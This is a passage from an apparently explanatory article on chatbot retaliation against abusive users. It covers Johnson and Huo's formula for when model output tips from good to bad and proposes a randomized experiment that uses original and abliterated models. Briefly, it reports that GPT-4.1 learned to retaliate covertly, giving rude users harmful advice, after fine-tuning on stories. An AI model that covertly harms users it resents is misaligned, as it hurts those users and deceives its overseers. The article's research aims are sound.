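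Differences in difficulty alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chatbots resolve 50% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, however the user behaves. If 70% of the calm corrections concern easy problems, but only 37% of the complaints with swearing do, the success rates are:

- Calm: 0.70 × 50% + 0.30 × 20% = 41%
- Swearing: 0.37 × 50% + 0.63 × 20% ≈ 31%

These figures match Searchable's, although swearing has no effect in the example. A fairer comparison would pair users who had the same problem and the same number of failed answers, or assign the wording at random.

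The worst kind of retaliation would be covert. GPT-4.1 learned to retaliate covertly when it was trained on short stories about an insulted character. Before that training, it very rarely gave rude users harmful advice.

Company policy may also reduce the help that abusive users get. 24 Kanal mentions that Anthropic has updated its usage rules for Claude to discourage cruelty in conversations. If a company restricts abusive users, a study should record those restrictions separately from what the model writes.

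### A formula for when a conversation turns harmful

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have proposed a formula for when a model's output changes from good to bad. The journal Patterns published it on October 8, 2026. The February preprint, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), derives the formula. It is relevant to retaliation because it describes how earlier parts of a conversation can keep influencing later replies.

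The formula represents each phrase as a vector inside the model. It compares two vectors by their dot product, which multiplies their matching numbers and adds the results. The dot product is larger when the vectors point the same way. The researchers averaged the vectors of six sample phrases to get a vector for good answers, *B*, and those of six others to get one for bad answers, *D*. For the question "Is the Earth flat?", a good phrase would be something like "The Earth is round" and a bad one something like "The Earth is flat".

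If the question is closer to the bad answers than to the good ones, the model gives a bad answer at once. Otherwise it starts with a good answer, which then becomes part of the text that the model reads before it continues. If good answers happen to be more closely aligned with bad answers than with each other (*B* · *D* is greater than *B* · *B*), every good phrase pulls the model a little further toward a bad one. The predicted number of good phrases before the change is:

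*N* = Σ (*P* · *B* − *P* · *D*) e^(*P* · *B*/*T*) / [(*B* · *D* − *B* · *B*) e^(*B* · *B*/*T*)]

Here *P* is each phrase in the conversation so far, Σ sums over all of them, and *T* is a scaling constant. The result is rounded up to a whole number, with a minimum of zero.

Johnson and Huo illustrate this with vectors of two numbers. The question is (0.4, −0.3), good answers are (0.8, 0) and bad answers are (0.9, 0.5). Someone asks the question, makes two remarks and asks it again. If the remarks lean toward the bad answers, at (0.2, 0.2), then with *T* = 1:

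*N* = (0.303 − 0.282) / 0.152 ≈ 0.14, which rounds up to 1

The model gives one good answer before it turns. If the remarks lean the other way, at (−0.2, −0.2), it gives four:

*N* = (0.303 + 0.205) / 0.152 ≈ 3.3, which rounds up to 4

Johnson and Huo say that anyone applying the formula can define "good" and "bad" as they like. If *B* stood for courteous replies and *D* for contemptuous ones, a user's insults might act like remarks that lean toward *D*. Because every earlier phrase stays in the sum, the insults would still count after the user became polite. The formula would then predict some retaliation even without a grudge, and that friendly messages could offset it. Applying the formula to rudeness is an extrapolation, since their main tests concerned false or harmful statements.

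### How well does the formula predict?

The February preprint tested six small models of 124 million to 410 million parameters, including OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Johnson and Huo asked each model three loaded questions, about the shape of the Earth, the dangers of vaccines and whether it is fun to hurt people. In 16 of 18 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether the bad answer would come immediately or later. After Johnson and Huo excluded two cases that were too close to call, it was right in 15 of 16.

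The formula was right in 16 of the 18 cases, only three more than a rule that always predicted "immediately", because most of the bad answers came immediately.

A second preprint, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), added a model with 12 billion parameters, and the total rose to 19 correct predictions out of 21. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* gives the same figure for the published paper. The formula works worst when several answers compete or when the meaning depends on a "not". For example, it barely distinguishes "The Earth is not flat" from "The Earth is flat".

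None of these models is a modern chat assistant with safety training. Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield, told Live Science that the researchers had reduced a huge system to one tiny component, "like explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug" (*Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*). He also objected that the formula leaves out safety training (UA.News, *Physicists propose formula for detecting undesirable AI responses*). Johnson replied that advanced systems work on the same mechanical principles. According to the February preprint, safety training could prevent the change for particular questions but cannot remove the underlying competition between answers.

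The formula was tested on models without trained refusals, so it has not been shown to predict how a chat assistant behaves before or after a bypass.

The May preprint also examined 207,443 chatbot replies from 3,278 real conversations. A reply was more likely to be harmful when a larger share of the earlier conversation was harmful (odds ratio 4.7, where 1 means no effect) or when the user's preceding message was harmful (odds ratio 2.7). The length of the conversation made almost no difference (odds ratio 1.04). If the same were true of hostility, it would count against Microsoft's emphasis on session length in its account of Bing. But the conversations came from only 19 people, all of whom had suffered harm, and the harmful content was not specifically hostile. Some people may also keep returning to dangerous subjects, which would link earlier and later replies even if the earlier ones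 did not cause the later ones.

*Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) presents an earlier version of the theory, using a simplified model with a single attention head, the component that weighs earlier words against each other. It concludes that adding "please" and "thank you" has a negligible effect on when the output turns bad. ScienceBlog's *Physics Breakthrough Reveals Why AI Systems Can Suddenly Turn On You* (2025) calls this conclusive, but the model is too simple to justify that. The finding also concerns routine polite phrases, and a user's insults could well have a larger effect.

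### The rude-opening experiment

A direct test of retaliation would randomly assign half of the conversations to open with a rude message and half with a polite one, matched in information and approximate length. The user would then send the same neutral request in every conversation, such as the question about the egg. Any difference in the replies beyond chance would come from the opening message. Neither the Lancaster study nor Searchable's analysis used this design.

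If the model answers an opening insult with sarcasm, the sarcasm stays in the context and may make the next reply sarcastic too. The researcher can run the test once with the model's real first reply and once with a fixed, neutral reply in its place. The first run measures the full effect of the user's rudeness, and the second measures the part that doesn't depend on how the model first replied.

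A third opening, in which the user is just as abusive about a landlord but doesn't criticize the chatbot, would help identify the cause. If the egg answer is equally curt after both kinds of abuse, the model is responding to hostile language in general. If it is curt only after insults to the chatbot, retaliation is a better description.

To find out whether a safety bypass matters, the researcher would run every opening on an original model and an abliterated version, along with a version that has had a random edit of equal size. Suppose that hostile replies to the neutral request occur at these invented rates:

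| | Polite opening | Rude opening |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Abliterated model | 0.6% | 3.0% |

Rudeness raises hostility by 0.5 percentage points in the original and by 2.4 in the abliterated model, so the interaction is 1.9 percentage points.

Detecting an interaction of this size with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm would take about 1,100 independent replies in each of the four conditions.

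The refusal-only account predicts no interaction between abliteration and rudeness, because losing refusals should not change how a model responds to insults. The released-hostility account predicts that the abliterated model will be more hostile even after a polite opening, and perhaps much more so after a rude one. On the role account, a rude opening may lead either version to play the other side of a quarrel. Practical requests should then return it to the assistant character, much as they kept models close to that character in the work on the Assistant Axis. On the damage account, an interaction may appear in some models but not others, and random edits should produce similar interactions.

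Neutral requests with checkable answers would make it easier to score the quality of the help. Asking several in a row would also show how quickly any effect fades.

To test whether ill will lasts, the researcher closes the session after the rude or polite opening and asks the neutral question in a new one, with the product's saved notes switched on in half of the cases and off in the rest. If the replies are worse only when the notes are on, the researcher can read the notes. A note such as "prefers short answers" might explain a curt reply just as well as a note about the insult.
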